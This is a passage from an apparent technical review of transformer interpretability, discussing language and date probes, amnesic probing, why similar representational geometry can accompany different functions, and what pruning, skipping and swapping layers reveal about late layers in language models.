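Each token is evidence for the languages in which it is common, and a probe can identify the language of most sentences by adding up this evidence, without any processing by the model. The scores for individual languages suggest that such surface clues matter a lot. Thai, the only language in the collection written in Thai script, had an F1 of 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer. Hindi, which shares its script with several others, stayed between 0.74 and 0.77. A classifier trained on the tokens alone would show how much the hidden states add, but Martins and Dunn do not report one.

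CLaS-Bench probably used the states of single tokens, since it measures the data for most of its other methods in tokens. A comma gives no clue about the language, and "de" is a common word in Spanish, French and Portuguese. A probe can identify the language from such tokens' states only after attention has added context. We should therefore expect probe accuracy to rise over the first layers, even if the whole sentence is enough to identify the language from the start.

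On this reading, both results can be true of the same model. The language can be read from the tokens together at every depth, and attention spreads it to each individual token over successive layers. Layer 14, less than halfway up the stack, would then be roughly where this spreading is complete. The two studies also differ in model size and training, so a direct test would use single tokens and averaged sentences in the same model.

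The headline scores are not comparable either. CLaS-Bench gave each probe as many samples from its own language as from all the others combined. Suppose a probe misclassifies 1% of the samples in each group, and we apply it to 100 samples from each of 32 languages. It detects 99 of the 100 samples in its own language but also flags 31 of the other 3,100, so nearly a quarter of its detections are wrong. A probe with 99% accuracy on balanced data can therefore have an F1 of about 0.86 on this set.

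It is also hard to infer from probe accuracy that the information is concentrated in layers 16 to 32, where CLaS-Bench locates it, because accuracy is already above 99% from layer 14 and has almost no room to improve. The falling similarity between language vectors is better evidence that something changes in those layers, but it measures how differently the model represents languages, which can increase while the amount of information stays the same. Both studies also used text in one language at a time, as Ng did, so their probes can't show whether late layers choose the language of the output.

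In Martins and Dunn's results, the F1 for English fell from 0.94 at layer 8 to 0.88 at layers 10 and 11, and was back at 0.94 by layer 13. With about 1,000 English test sentences, this drop is larger than we would expect from chance. It may be related to the English-leaning middle layers that other researchers have seen with the logit lens, and could mean that sentences in other languages look more like English in layers 10 and 11. But the average over all languages hardly moved, so any such effect was small.

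### Control tasks and amnesic probing

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe reads a property from the hidden states or learns to predict it during its own training. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If it does nearly as well on the random labels as on real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

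Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to try to test whether a model uses the property a probe detects, something a control task doesn't do. The method removes the property from the hidden states with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues had published a year earlier. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats until no linear classifier works. The model then runs on the altered states. If its predictions get worse by more than they do after removing the same number of random directions, the property probably mattered. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property would hurt the model's predictions.

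### A date that the probe can read and the model may not need

In *When and How Long?* (May 2026), Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss removed what a probe reads from a layer. They also searched that layer for what the model depended on most, and measured how far this was from what the probe reads.

They asked models questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, has 26 layers and answered 42% of the questions correctly. The probe had to recover a date's position in the year as a point on a circle, so that 31 December is next to 1 January:

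```
target  =  ( sin(2πd/365), cos(2πd/365) )      for day d of the year
```

At layer 1, the second layer of the model, the probe reached an R² of 0.981. They then removed the part of the state that lies in the probe's subspace, the small set of directions the probe reads:

```
h  →  h − h U Uᵀ       where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1
```

Accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points, about as little as when they removed random directions. They also trained a four-dimensional subspace at the same layer so that removing it would do as much damage as possible, using 232 questions for training and 100 others for testing. Removing it lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%.

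To compare the two subspaces, they used principal angles. One finds the two directions, one from each subspace, that are closest to each other, then the next closest pair perpendicular to the first, and so on. The average of these angles, which Fadnavis and colleagues call the readout-mediator angle, was 88 degrees. That is what we would expect by chance. In a space with *d* dimensions, the average squared cosine between two random *k*-dimensional subspaces is

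```
k / d  =  4 / 2,304  ≈  0.0017
```

which corresponds to about 88 degrees. So the probe's subspace was no closer to the damaging one than a random subspace would be. Probes for the month or the season gave much the same angle, as did nonlinear probes. The results were similar for single-digit addition, where a probe with a perfect R² had no effect when removed, while removing the trained subspace cost 68 points. In three other models with up to 9 billion parameters, removing a trained subspace cost 44 to 51 points on the date questions, compared with at most 0.2 for random ones.

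We should generally expect a regression probe's direction to differ from the direction the model writes along, because the probe uses whichever combination of coordinates gives the cleanest reading, and that combination also depends on the noise. Suppose a model writes a property *z* into the first coordinate, and both coordinates contain the same large, unrelated fluctuation *n*. The state is (z + n, n), and the best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first. It reads along (1, −1) although the model wrote along (1, 0). CLaS-Bench provides a practical example, in which probe directions scored 48.6 out of 100 at switching the output language, while simple differences between average states scored 84.5.

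### How strong the date result is

The comparison with random subspaces makes the trained subspace look more special than it is. Removing the trained subspace took away 19% of the state's length, compared with 4% for a random subspace and 3% for the probe's. A fairer control would remove a similar amount. The closest in the paper is the subspace of the four directions in which the states vary most. Removing that subspace caused a drop of 18.5 points, even though it was also nearly perpendicular to the trained subspace (about 87 degrees). An angle close to 90 degrees therefore doesn't show that a subspace is irrelevant. Fadnavis and colleagues acknowledge this in principle and rely on the ablation as well as the angle.

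It is also doubtful that the trained subspace holds the calculation of durations. In one of the tests, no answer began with a number after the subspace was removed, so the model had not simply miscounted. The loss on the correct answer rose by about 69 nats (units of natural logarithm), whereas guessing at random among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a total loss of only about 12.5. The ablation thus pushed the model away from the correct answer, far beyond what lost information would explain. Accuracy on simple sums and counting stayed at 100%, so the damage was not general. But the features that aligned best with the subspace at layer 1 responded to "is" and other forms of "to be", not to dates. The subspace may therefore have more to do with the form of the question than with dates.

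Another possible reason that removing the probe's subspace had little effect is the position where it was removed. According to the paper's appendix, the ablation acts on the "pre-token position", apparently the last token before the answer. If so, the dates remained intact at their own tokens, and attention in the next 24 layers could still copy them to the last token. Removing date information from the last token at layer 1 would then do little harm even if the model used exactly the directions that the probe reads.

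The untrained model is the simplest warning in the study. Fadnavis and colleagues applied the date probe to Pythia 1.4B before its first training step, when its weights were random, and got an R² of 0.956. This looks impressive, but the circular target makes high scores easy. A probe that knew only the month and always guessed the middle of it would already score

```
R²  ≈  ( sin 15° / (π/12) )²  ≈  0.977
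```

because a month covers 30 degrees of the circle. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so its states still reveal whether the text contained "March" or "October". The probe on Gemma at layer 1, with 0.981, did only slightly better than the month alone would allow.

The untrained model also shows that the location of a peak can mean little. Its best layer for reading dates was layer 21 of 24, which on its own could suggest that late layers specialise in dates, even though the network had learned nothing. At later checkpoints the best layer was 14, 12, 23, 11, 3 and finally 4, while R² rose from 0.953 to 0.998. When scores are this high in every layer, small differences decide which layer ranks first.

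### What the date study adds about late layers

The introduction to *When and How Long?* cites a probe at layer 20, but the main ablations are at layer 1. The layers tested in the other models were also early, the deepest being layer 8 of Qwen2.5 7B. To check whether the choice of layer mattered, Fadnavis and colleagues trained date probes at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and measured their angles to the trained subspace. The angle was close to 89 degrees at every layer, including 89.0 at layer 22 and 89.8 at the last layer. They conclude that the probe does not line up at any layer with what the model uses.

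However, they compared every probe with the same subspace, the one from layer 1, and a model can hold the same information in different directions at different depths. The date probes all decode the day of the year, but the median squared cosine between the layer 1 probe and a probe at another layer was 0.003, or a nearly perpendicular angle of about 87 degrees. We would therefore expect a large angle between a late probe and an early causal subspace whether or not the model uses the information the late probe decodes.

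The layer-1 subspace also becomes less prominent with depth. At layer 1, it contained 26 times as much of the state's squared length as a random subspace would, but at the last layer only about twice as much. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, gave its highest score for the date questions at layer 24, where it was 1.90, compared with 0.14 at layer 1. If late layers do something important for these answers, they may use quite different directions from those at layer 1.

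Fadnavis and colleagues propose a role for the late layers. In their account, the MLPs in layers 18 and 19 read the position of a date in the calendar, and those in layers 20 to 25 convert it into a duration. If so, late layers do more than put a finished meaning into words. But part of the evidence is again alignment with the layer-1 subspace. The share of the late updates that fell into this subspace peaked at layer 20, at 3.2 times the chance level of 0.17%, so more than 99% of that update lay outside it. Removing the MLP output of any single layer from 18 to 24 raised the loss, by 0.26 on average, so these layers contribute to the answer in some way. Testing whether they use the date that a probe can decode there would require training both the probe and the damaging subspace at a late layer, and removing each at the date tokens as well as at the last token.

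## Why similar geometry can go with different functions

A small change to a hidden state can affect the output more than a large one. Suppose a state is (10, 0, 0.1) and the model chooses between two tokens by the sign of the third coordinate. Adding (0, 3, 0) turns the state by 17 degrees and lowers the cosine between the old and new states to 0.96, but the choice stays the same. Adding (0, 0, −0.2), which is one-fifteenth as long, turns the state by about one degree and leaves the cosine at 0.9998, but it flips the choice.

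These numbers are invented, so they show only that geometry and function can diverge, not how far or how often they do. Researchers have worked out exactly how far they can diverge in small networks.

### The same outputs from different hidden states

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed a network that multiplies its input by one matrix and the result by another, with no nonlinearity in between:

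```
h  =  W₁ x
ŷ  =  W₂ h
```

They assume that training minimises the squared error and that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower. They assume nothing about the training data or the learning algorithm. The core of the argument is that any invertible matrix Q gives another network with the same outputs:

```
W₁ → Q W₁        W₂ → W₂ Q⁻¹        h → Q h
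W₂ Q⁻¹ Q W₁  =  W₂ W₁
```

Q changes the hidden states and the angles between them. For example, two inputs might have the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. If Q adds the second coordinate to the first and then shrinks the second to a tenth, the states become (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), with a cosine of 0.995. The new output matrix recovers the old states by multiplying the second coordinate by ten and subtracting the result from the first.

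The full theorem also allows the hidden layer to represent features of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights cancel them. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to choose weights that solve a small learning task perfectly while the hidden states of its items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

The network's function can also change while every hidden state stays the same, if only W₂ changes.

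This matters for methods of comparing networks. Braun and colleagues varied the weights at random among equally good solutions, then used linear regression to predict one network's hidden states from another's. The score depended mainly on what kind of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function. Csordás and colleagues' regression between two sizes of Qwen2.5 is open to the same objection.

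Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did the same with two trained image classifiers, applying an invertible matrix to the last hidden layer and building its inverse into the classifier's weights. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between hidden states changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other.

### Moving the similarity almost anywhere

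Real networks have nonlinearities, which rule out most choices of Q. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, found that a great deal of freedom remains in networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. If neuron *j* has input weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and output weights aⱼ, then

```
output            =  Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)
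similarity table  =  Σⱼ vⱼ vⱼᵀ
```

where σ is the nonlinear function and vⱼ lists the neuron's activation on each test input. The similarity table contains the dot product of the hidden states for every pair of inputs. Each neuron contributes its own term to the table, whatever its output weights are.

Three changes alter the table without affecting the output. One can add neurons whose output weights are zero or cancel out, or duplicate a neuron and split its output weights between the copies. With the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, one can also multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number α and divide its output weights by α. This multiplies the neuron's term in the table by α².

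Suppose another network has the same nonlinearity but computes something entirely different. We can add copies of its hidden neurons to the first network with output weights of zero, which leaves the first network's output unchanged. If we then scale up the copies' input weights, their terms eventually outweigh all the others, and the two tables correlate almost perfectly.

For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues prove the stronger result that the correlation with any reference table, including one from brain recordings, can be made arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. This requires that no test input is a combination of the others with weights that add up to 1, which is normally true if there are no more inputs than input coordinates. The network must also be wide. For 100 test inputs, they show that 4,949 neurons more than the function needs are enough to reach the full range.

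### What training does with this freedom

Nobody trains a network to hide an elephant, so these constructions might never occur in practice. Braun and colleagues asked what would favour hidden states that reflect the task. Good performance on new data does not, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error of a network that fits its training data is

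```
expected error  =  (‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant) / 2P
```

where H contains the hidden states for all P training inputs. The first term arises because the hidden states multiply any noise in W₂, and the second because W₂ multiplies any noise in W₁. In the example above, undoing Q took an output weight of ten, which would also amplify noise tenfold. The solutions that minimise this error all have the same similarity table, which the training data determine.

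Theiss and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, nonlinear networks with the smallest total squared weights similarly have only one possible table, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output. Most language model developers use weight decay, so their models are probably less arbitrary than the constructed networks. However, these proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, and weight decay does not guarantee the smallest total.

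Ordinary training can also produce misleading geometry. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two independent properties of its input, one simple and linear, the other highly nonlinear. The network got both right on all new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the linear property explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%.

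The two properties matter equally to the output, but a PCA plot of these states shows clear clusters for the easy property and almost no sign of the hard one. Comparisons between networks can be biased toward easy tasks in the same way. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks. Comparisons using cosine similarity had a similar bias.

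The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned first tend to take up more of the representation. It narrowed when the researchers trained networks on the hard task first. Networks can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which produce different patterns of activity. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, toward common features as well as easy ones.

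This is another reason to be careful with Ng's plots of 64 sentences. Language and topic are both easy to recognise from a sentence's words. A feature that explains 5% of the variance could be essential to what the same layers compute without affecting the plot.

Lampinen and colleagues still see some use in such analyses. The easy features that these analyses reveal do have a causal role, and two networks that look alike usually share at least some computation. But the analyses are incomplete, and interventions do not fully solve this because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same tools.

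### Rotating the residual stream

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) points out that in a transformer with normalisation layers, the argument with Q works only for orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. A general invertible matrix changes different states' lengths by different factors, so multiplying by Q and then normalising gives a different result from normalising and then multiplying by Q.

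Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that rotation does work. They use it to compress language models. For an orthogonal matrix R,

```
Norm(h R)  =  Norm(h) R
```

so one can rotate the embeddings and everything that the sublayers write to the stream by R, and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it. Since each layer adds to what is already there, the whole stream must rotate by the same R. The final unembedding then undoes the rotation, and the logits are unchanged. The formula is for RMSNorm, the kind of normalisation in Llama and Qwen. Its learned scale factors are no obstacle, because one can first absorb them into the weights that come next.

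But rotations also preserve every length and angle, so the relative norms of updates, the update cosines and the similarities between sentences would all be the same in the rotated model. Unlike the symmetries in the small networks, this one gives no reason to distrust these measurements.

Models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, are a partial exception. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of a state's coordinates from each of them, so adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect on any later layer, but it can still change the cosines. This is only one direction among hundreds or thousands, but a large value along it can dominate a cosine, as with the rogue dimensions.

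At the top of the stack, the output even constrains the geometry. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) considers two models whose final states have the same number of dimensions and that give identical logits for every input. If the final states and the unembedding columns each span all the dimensions, an invertible linear map must relate the final states of one model to those of the other. We can go further for models with RMSNorm. If we fold the scale factors into the unembedding, all the normalised final states have the same length. A linear map that preserves the length of enough different states must be a rotation or reflection, so the cosines between final states must be the same in both models.

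Real models never make exactly the same predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen and Marconato (2025) prove that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee similar representations, for a family of models that includes autoregressive language models. KL divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. Lee and Kondor's theorem also concerns only the final states. In lower layers, two models can represent the same text differently if their later layers differ too.

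### Directions that later layers respond to

The two updates in the opening example have different effects because the choice of token depends on only one coordinate, not because of any symmetry. In a transformer, everything above a given layer acts like a complicated version of that choice, responding more to some directions than to others.

For small changes, this sensitivity has a simple form. If δ is a change to a hidden state, then

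```
KL  ≈  ½ δ G δᵀ          with  G = J F Jᵀ
```

KL is the divergence between the old and new next-token predictions. J is the Jacobian from this state to the normalised final state, and F describes how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to changes in that final state. In the opening example, if we ignore normalisation, G is zero except for a single entry *g* for the third coordinate. The formula gives 0 for the update (0, 3, 0) and 0.02*g* for (0, 0, −0.2). Lengths and cosines weight all directions equally, as if G were the identity matrix.

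Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the formula on 11 language models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The tests made small changes at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth. Across 99 measurements, the median ratio of actual to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. *FishBack* (2026), which uses the formula to steer models, describes G as highly anisotropic, so the effect of a change depends strongly on its direction.

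Two nearly parallel directions can even have opposite effects. In the opening example, (1, 0, 0.1) and (1, 0, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98 but push the choice of token in opposite directions. The same can happen in a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few feature directions. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two features can have nearly parallel directions while their estimated effects on the output oppose each other.

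The date study in Gemma 2 2B may be a practical case of unequal sensitivity, since the directions the probe read were nearly perpendicular to the ones whose removal destroyed the answers. Picozzi's comparison of ten models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, is another. For each model, Picozzi ranked pairs of texts by how much their next-token predictions differed, and again by how far apart their hidden states were. The prediction rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 between models. The hidden-state rankings had a correlation of 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last layer, even though only a normalisation and one matrix separate the last layer from the prediction. Distances between hidden states evidently depend on much that the unembedding removes or shrinks.

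The small relative updates in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B are therefore compatible with almost any function. If the sensitive coordinate determined whether the output was in Spanish or Portuguese, a late layer could switch the language with an update that barely affects the cosine similarity. A layer that corrected a sum, or did nothing important, could produce the same curve.

One could measure late updates with G instead, but the formula is an approximation for small changes. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) finds that it predicts changes in the output well at moderate sizes. A whole layer's update may be too large for it, particularly in the last few layers, where updates grow again. The formula also measures only how much the prediction changes, not whether the change concerns meaning, language or spelling.

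### A proof that similar representations do imply similar function

A theorem from January 2026 seems to contradict the dissociation results. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity. If Z₁ and Z₂ are two representations of an input X, and Y is any label that one can compute from X, their definitions are

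```
representationally similar:     I(X; Z₂ | Z₁)  =  I(X; Z₁ | Z₂)  =  0
functionally similar for Y:     I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁)  =  I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂)  =  0
```

The first line means that, given one representation, the other adds no information about the input. It therefore adds no information about a label computed from the input either.

Almudévar and Ortega also give a version for observers with limited abilities, such as those restricted to linear maps. If a linear map turns Z₁ exactly into Z₂, then any linear readout that works on Z₂ also works on Z₁ after applying that map. The converse fails because two representations can support the same task and differ in everything irrelevant to it.

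Almudévar and Ortega's findings are compatible with those of Braun and colleagues because the two groups use "function" differently. Almudévar and Ortega mean what a suitable new readout could extract from the states, while Braun and colleagues mean what the network outputs with its existing weights. Two networks with the same W₁ and different W₂ have identical representations, so they are functionally similar for every task in Almudévar and Ortega's sense, but they give different answers.

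"Similar" also has a stricter meaning than a high cosine. Suppose a layer adds (0, 0, −0.2) to every state. Adding 0.2 back to the third coordinate undoes this, so the states before and after the layer are equivalent under these definitions. Yet the layer changes the choice of token for every state whose third coordinate was between 0 and 0.2.

The definitions are poorly suited to finding out what a layer does. Picozzi cites a result that, under mild conditions, different texts almost always lead to different hidden states in a transformer. An observer with unlimited abilities could recover the text from any layer, so all layers would be equivalent under the definitions. If the observer can use only linear maps, the definitions do distinguish layers, but only by what a linear probe could recover from them.

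Almudévar and Ortega compared hidden-state similarity with a measure closer to a network's own computation. They trained a "stitcher", a simple map that converts one network's hidden states into input for the rest of another network, and measured how much accuracy survived. Among 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, pairs with nearly identical representations almost always kept over 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity did too. This supports using very high similarity as evidence that two layers hold the same usable information, but a similarity well below 1 is not enough to tell whether they do. The experiments did not include transformers.

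### Geometric measures that track the output

Another reply is that some geometric measure may still follow the output closely in real language models, even if similar geometry can in principle go with different functions. Two studies from 2026 report such measures.

Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, tried to replace each layer with a simpler function that treats every token separately. For each hidden state, Yoo found the 64 most similar states in the data and fitted a linear map from their values before the layer to their values after it. Yoo measured the geometric error as the distance between the fitted state and the real one, relative to the length of the real state. Yoo then put the fitted state into the model, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the KL divergence from the original prediction.

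Larger errors went with larger changes in the output. The average Spearman rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models, 0.61 and 0.87 in two Mamba models (which have no attention), and only 0.32 in the small DistilGPT2.

We should expect much of this from any network, since a bigger disturbance usually does more damage. Testing random errors of the same size would show how much the direction adds, but Yoo does not report such a test. When the data are split by size of error, the correlation between an error's size and its effect is 0.80 among the smaller errors, where the linear maps fitted well, but only 0.06 among the largest, where they fitted badly.

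Yoo concludes that the important computation is concentrated in the part of the update that the fitted maps miss. However, the intervention removes only that part, and Yoo doesn't compare this with removing the part the maps capture. The measure also differs from the update cosine because it concerns how well one can imitate a layer, and a layer with a tiny but decisive update could be easy or hard to imitate.

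In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) compared hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They took the hidden state of a token near the end of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and measured the angle between every pair. In early layers, the angle was unrelated to how different the two predictions were. In roughly the last third of the layers, larger angles went with more different predictions. Ordinary distance, which also depends on the lengths of the states, showed no stable relationship to this difference at any depth.

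They then tested whether the angles affect the model's answers, using questions such as "Which month is four months from May?" In the last third of the layers, they could push the model towards another answer by turning the last token's state to the average direction for that answer while keeping its length the same. Changing only the length did not do this in any layer.

Some of this follows from the architecture. The final normalisation means that angles must matter by the end and that a change of length can matter only indirectly. But the architecture does not require the relationship to begin a third of the way from the top. This is the best evidence that cosines between late states are more than a convenient summary, although it concerns angles between different tokens' states, not the angle between a state and its update.

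It is less clear that the change marks a new kind of computation. Shifting the starting month at its own token worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and shifting the answer at the last token worked after that. We would expect this pattern if attention copied the relevant information to the last token about two thirds of the way up. Before that point, the last token's states would contain little about the answer, so their averages would give no useful direction. The later layers might still be calculating the month, or they might be converting a month already calculated into its name. Every answer in the experiment is the name of a month, so steering the model from one answer to another cannot show which of these is happening.

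## Skipping, removing and repeating layers

If a layer barely turns the hidden state, as measured by update norms and cosines, the layers above it receive almost the same input with or without it, so deleting it should do little harm. Developers have a practical reason to test this prediction, because a model with fewer layers is smaller and faster.

### Choosing layers by how little they turn the state

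Two papers from 2024 established the approach. *ShortGPT*, by Men, Xu and colleagues, scores single layers by their "block influence". *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, by Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, scores a run of *n* consecutive layers by the angle between the states before and after it:

```
block influence   =  1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₊₁)
angular distance  =  arccos( cos(hₗ, hₗ₊ₙ) ) / π
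```

Block influence and angular distance are both averaged over many texts. A layer whose input and output have a cosine of 0.99 has a block influence of 0.01 and an angular distance of 0.045, or 8 degrees out of 180. ShortGPT deletes the layers with the lowest scores, wherever they are in the model. Gromov and colleagues delete the run of consecutive layers with the smallest angle, then briefly fine-tune the remaining layers to repair the damage.

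The two scores can conflict. Suppose one layer turns the state by 10 degrees and the next turns it back. Each has a block influence of 0.015, but the angular distance across the pair is zero. Deleting both looks harmless, while deleting only one may leave the other's turn uncorrected. Patrawala and colleagues found that the updates of adjacent layers often oppose each other, so this matters in practice.

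Csordás and colleagues report that Gromov and colleagues could remove half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but that the model got worse at mathematics. Every similar study that Csordás and colleagues reviewed found the same pattern.

They expect maths to be sensitive because the model must build one result on another, which takes several layers in sequence. But the form of the answer could also explain the difference. MMLU requires a single letter, whereas a worked solution to a maths problem can take hundreds of tokens, and one wrong token can make the final answer wrong.

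### When similar states do not mean removable layers

Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, question whether scoring layers one at a time is the best way to choose which ones to remove. They used CKA to compare every pair of layers in 13 models and found that many layers far apart also have similar states. Their pruning method groups similar layers, keeps the one with the highest block influence in each group, and fine-tunes the result. With half of the layers removed, it gave lower perplexity than ShortGPT's ranking in 12 of the 13 models, although two of those 12 differences were small enough to be effectively ties.

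They stress that similar non-adjacent pairs outnumber similar adjacent ones by a factor of 3.6 to 15.9. This is partly because a model has far more non-adjacent pairs. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, 26 of the 27 adjacent pairs passed their similarity threshold, compared with 125 of the other 351. Layers 0 to 2 of this model also fell into the same group as layers 19 to 27. The first layers work on barely processed tokens and the last ones produce the prediction, so similar states don't necessarily mean that the layers are interchangeable.

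Block influence does help in choosing which layers to keep. Usama and Jung pruned Llama 3.1 8B by keeping one layer from each group. After fine-tuning, perplexity was 35 when they kept the layer that turned the state most, and 450 when they kept the most typical layer. But fine-tuning limits what pruning can show about the original model, because the remaining layers may learn to do what the deleted ones did.

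In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) removed blocks of two to four layers without fine-tuning. In five Pythia models, removing the blocks with the most similar states usually reduced performance much less than removing those with the least similar states. However, the least similar blocks were in the early layers in 13 of 15 cases, so simply avoiding early layers would have led to nearly the same choices.

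In Amber-7B, a 32-layer model, the rule failed:

| Layers removed | Block with the most similar states | Perplexity | Block with the least similar states | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.0 | | 11.0 |
| Two | 27–28 | 55.7 | 1–2 | 26.9 |
| Three | 27–29 | 32.1 | 8–10 | 25.7 |
| Four | 26–29 | 49.9 | 7–10 | 34.8 |

The blocks with the most similar states were all late, and removing them did more damage each time. High similarity between late states therefore doesn't show that the layers are redundant, even in the limited sense that the model can work without them.

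### Layers labelled "idle"

Some researchers still infer redundancy from the cosine alone. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) divides a model's layers into those for conceptualisation, reasoning and "textualisation", meaning putting a result into words. It then splits the reasoning layers into active and idle ones. A layer counts as idle if it belongs to a run in which neighbouring states have a cosine above 0.94, a threshold set just below the observed peak of about 0.95.

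In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this made layers 20 to 29 idle on two sets of logic problems and layers 22 to 29 idle on two other sets, one of them GSM8K. That left only the last two of the 32 layers for textualisation. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had no idle layers on three of the four sets.

A cosine of 0.95 is not especially close to 1, because it means each layer turns the state by 18 degrees, and ten such turns can add up to 53 degrees.

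Shao and colleagues never delete the idle layers. Instead, they reduced the weights of one group of layers at a time to 4-bit precision, to find out which group limits performance. These are the resulting accuracies for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over eight runs:

| Task | Active layers reduced | Idle layers reduced | Last two layers reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic) | 42.4% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
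| FOLIO (logic) | 51.3% | 52.8% | 52.5% |
| LogicalDeduction | 43.2% | 48.9% | 48.6% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 59.0% | 62.0% | 61.4% |

Reducing the precision of the active layers did the most damage, but this group contains 18 to 20 layers, so it also received the most rounding error. The scores for the idle layers and the last two layers differ by less than one point, which is within the variation between runs. By this test, the last two layers, which supposedly write the answer, are as dispensable as the idle layers, which supposedly do nothing. But the test is mild because the rounding method is designed to preserve each layer's output.

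Another of their experiments counts against calling these layers idle. Fine-tuning only the idle layers raised the model's GSM8K score from 50.0% to 65.2%, while fine-tuning only the last two raised it to 56.5%. Changes in the idle layers clearly affect the output, although the gain may come partly from learning the expected answer format, and layers that do little before training could still learn to do more.

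### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested layers at every depth rather than choosing them by geometry. In eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, they either skipped a layer or swapped it with its neighbour, without fine-tuning, and compared the models' predictions on ordinary text before and after.

The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. This range must exclude the first layer, because skipping or swapping it made every model's predictions nearly random. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less damage than deleting one. The last layers were also sensitive. In some models, though not in GPT-2, swapping the final two did about as much damage as losing the first.

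Even at 95% agreement per token, the altered model would match the original for 14 tokens in a row only about half the time, if errors at different tokens were independent. Long answers are therefore likely to diverge, which may be another reason why removing layers harms maths more than multiple-choice questions.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with probes, the logit lens and an analysis of attention and individual neurons to propose four stages:

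| Stage | Rough position | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | first layers | join the tokens of a word or name | attention falls mostly on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | up to about the middle | build up features of meaning | probes for word sense do best near the middle, while logit-lens predictions remain uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | from about the middle | turn features into likely next tokens | logit-lens predictions approach the final one |
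| Residual sharpening | about the last tenth | remove obsolete features and unlikely tokens | MLP outputs are longest, and neurons that suppress tokens become common |

They say the boundaries between stages are approximate and that several stages may overlap within one layer. The last two stages together resemble the decoding phase of the three-phase hypothesis, but they concern the next token in general, not the choice of a language. If this account is right, most of the conversion into tokens happens in layers that can be removed one at a time without breaking the model.

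A model can be sensitive to losing its last layer even if that layer has no special role. Damage there goes straight to the unembedding, whereas later layers may repair some of the damage from deleting a middle layer. The last layers also make large updates, so we would expect from the geometry alone that removing them would matter.

The last layers sometimes make the prediction less sharp. Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens across the layers of 29 models as they completed short stories about relatives. About two thirds of the way up, every model gave high probability to words such as "grandson" and "aunt". In almost all of them, this probability fell in the final layers and the predictions became more spread out. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on the longest stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the output, where its most likely token was often a fill-in-the-blank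 line. Curth and colleagues think this happened partly because they did not use the model's chat format. They suggest that the final layers may also improve calibration by reducing overconfidence.

### Effects on the current token and on later ones

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed:

```
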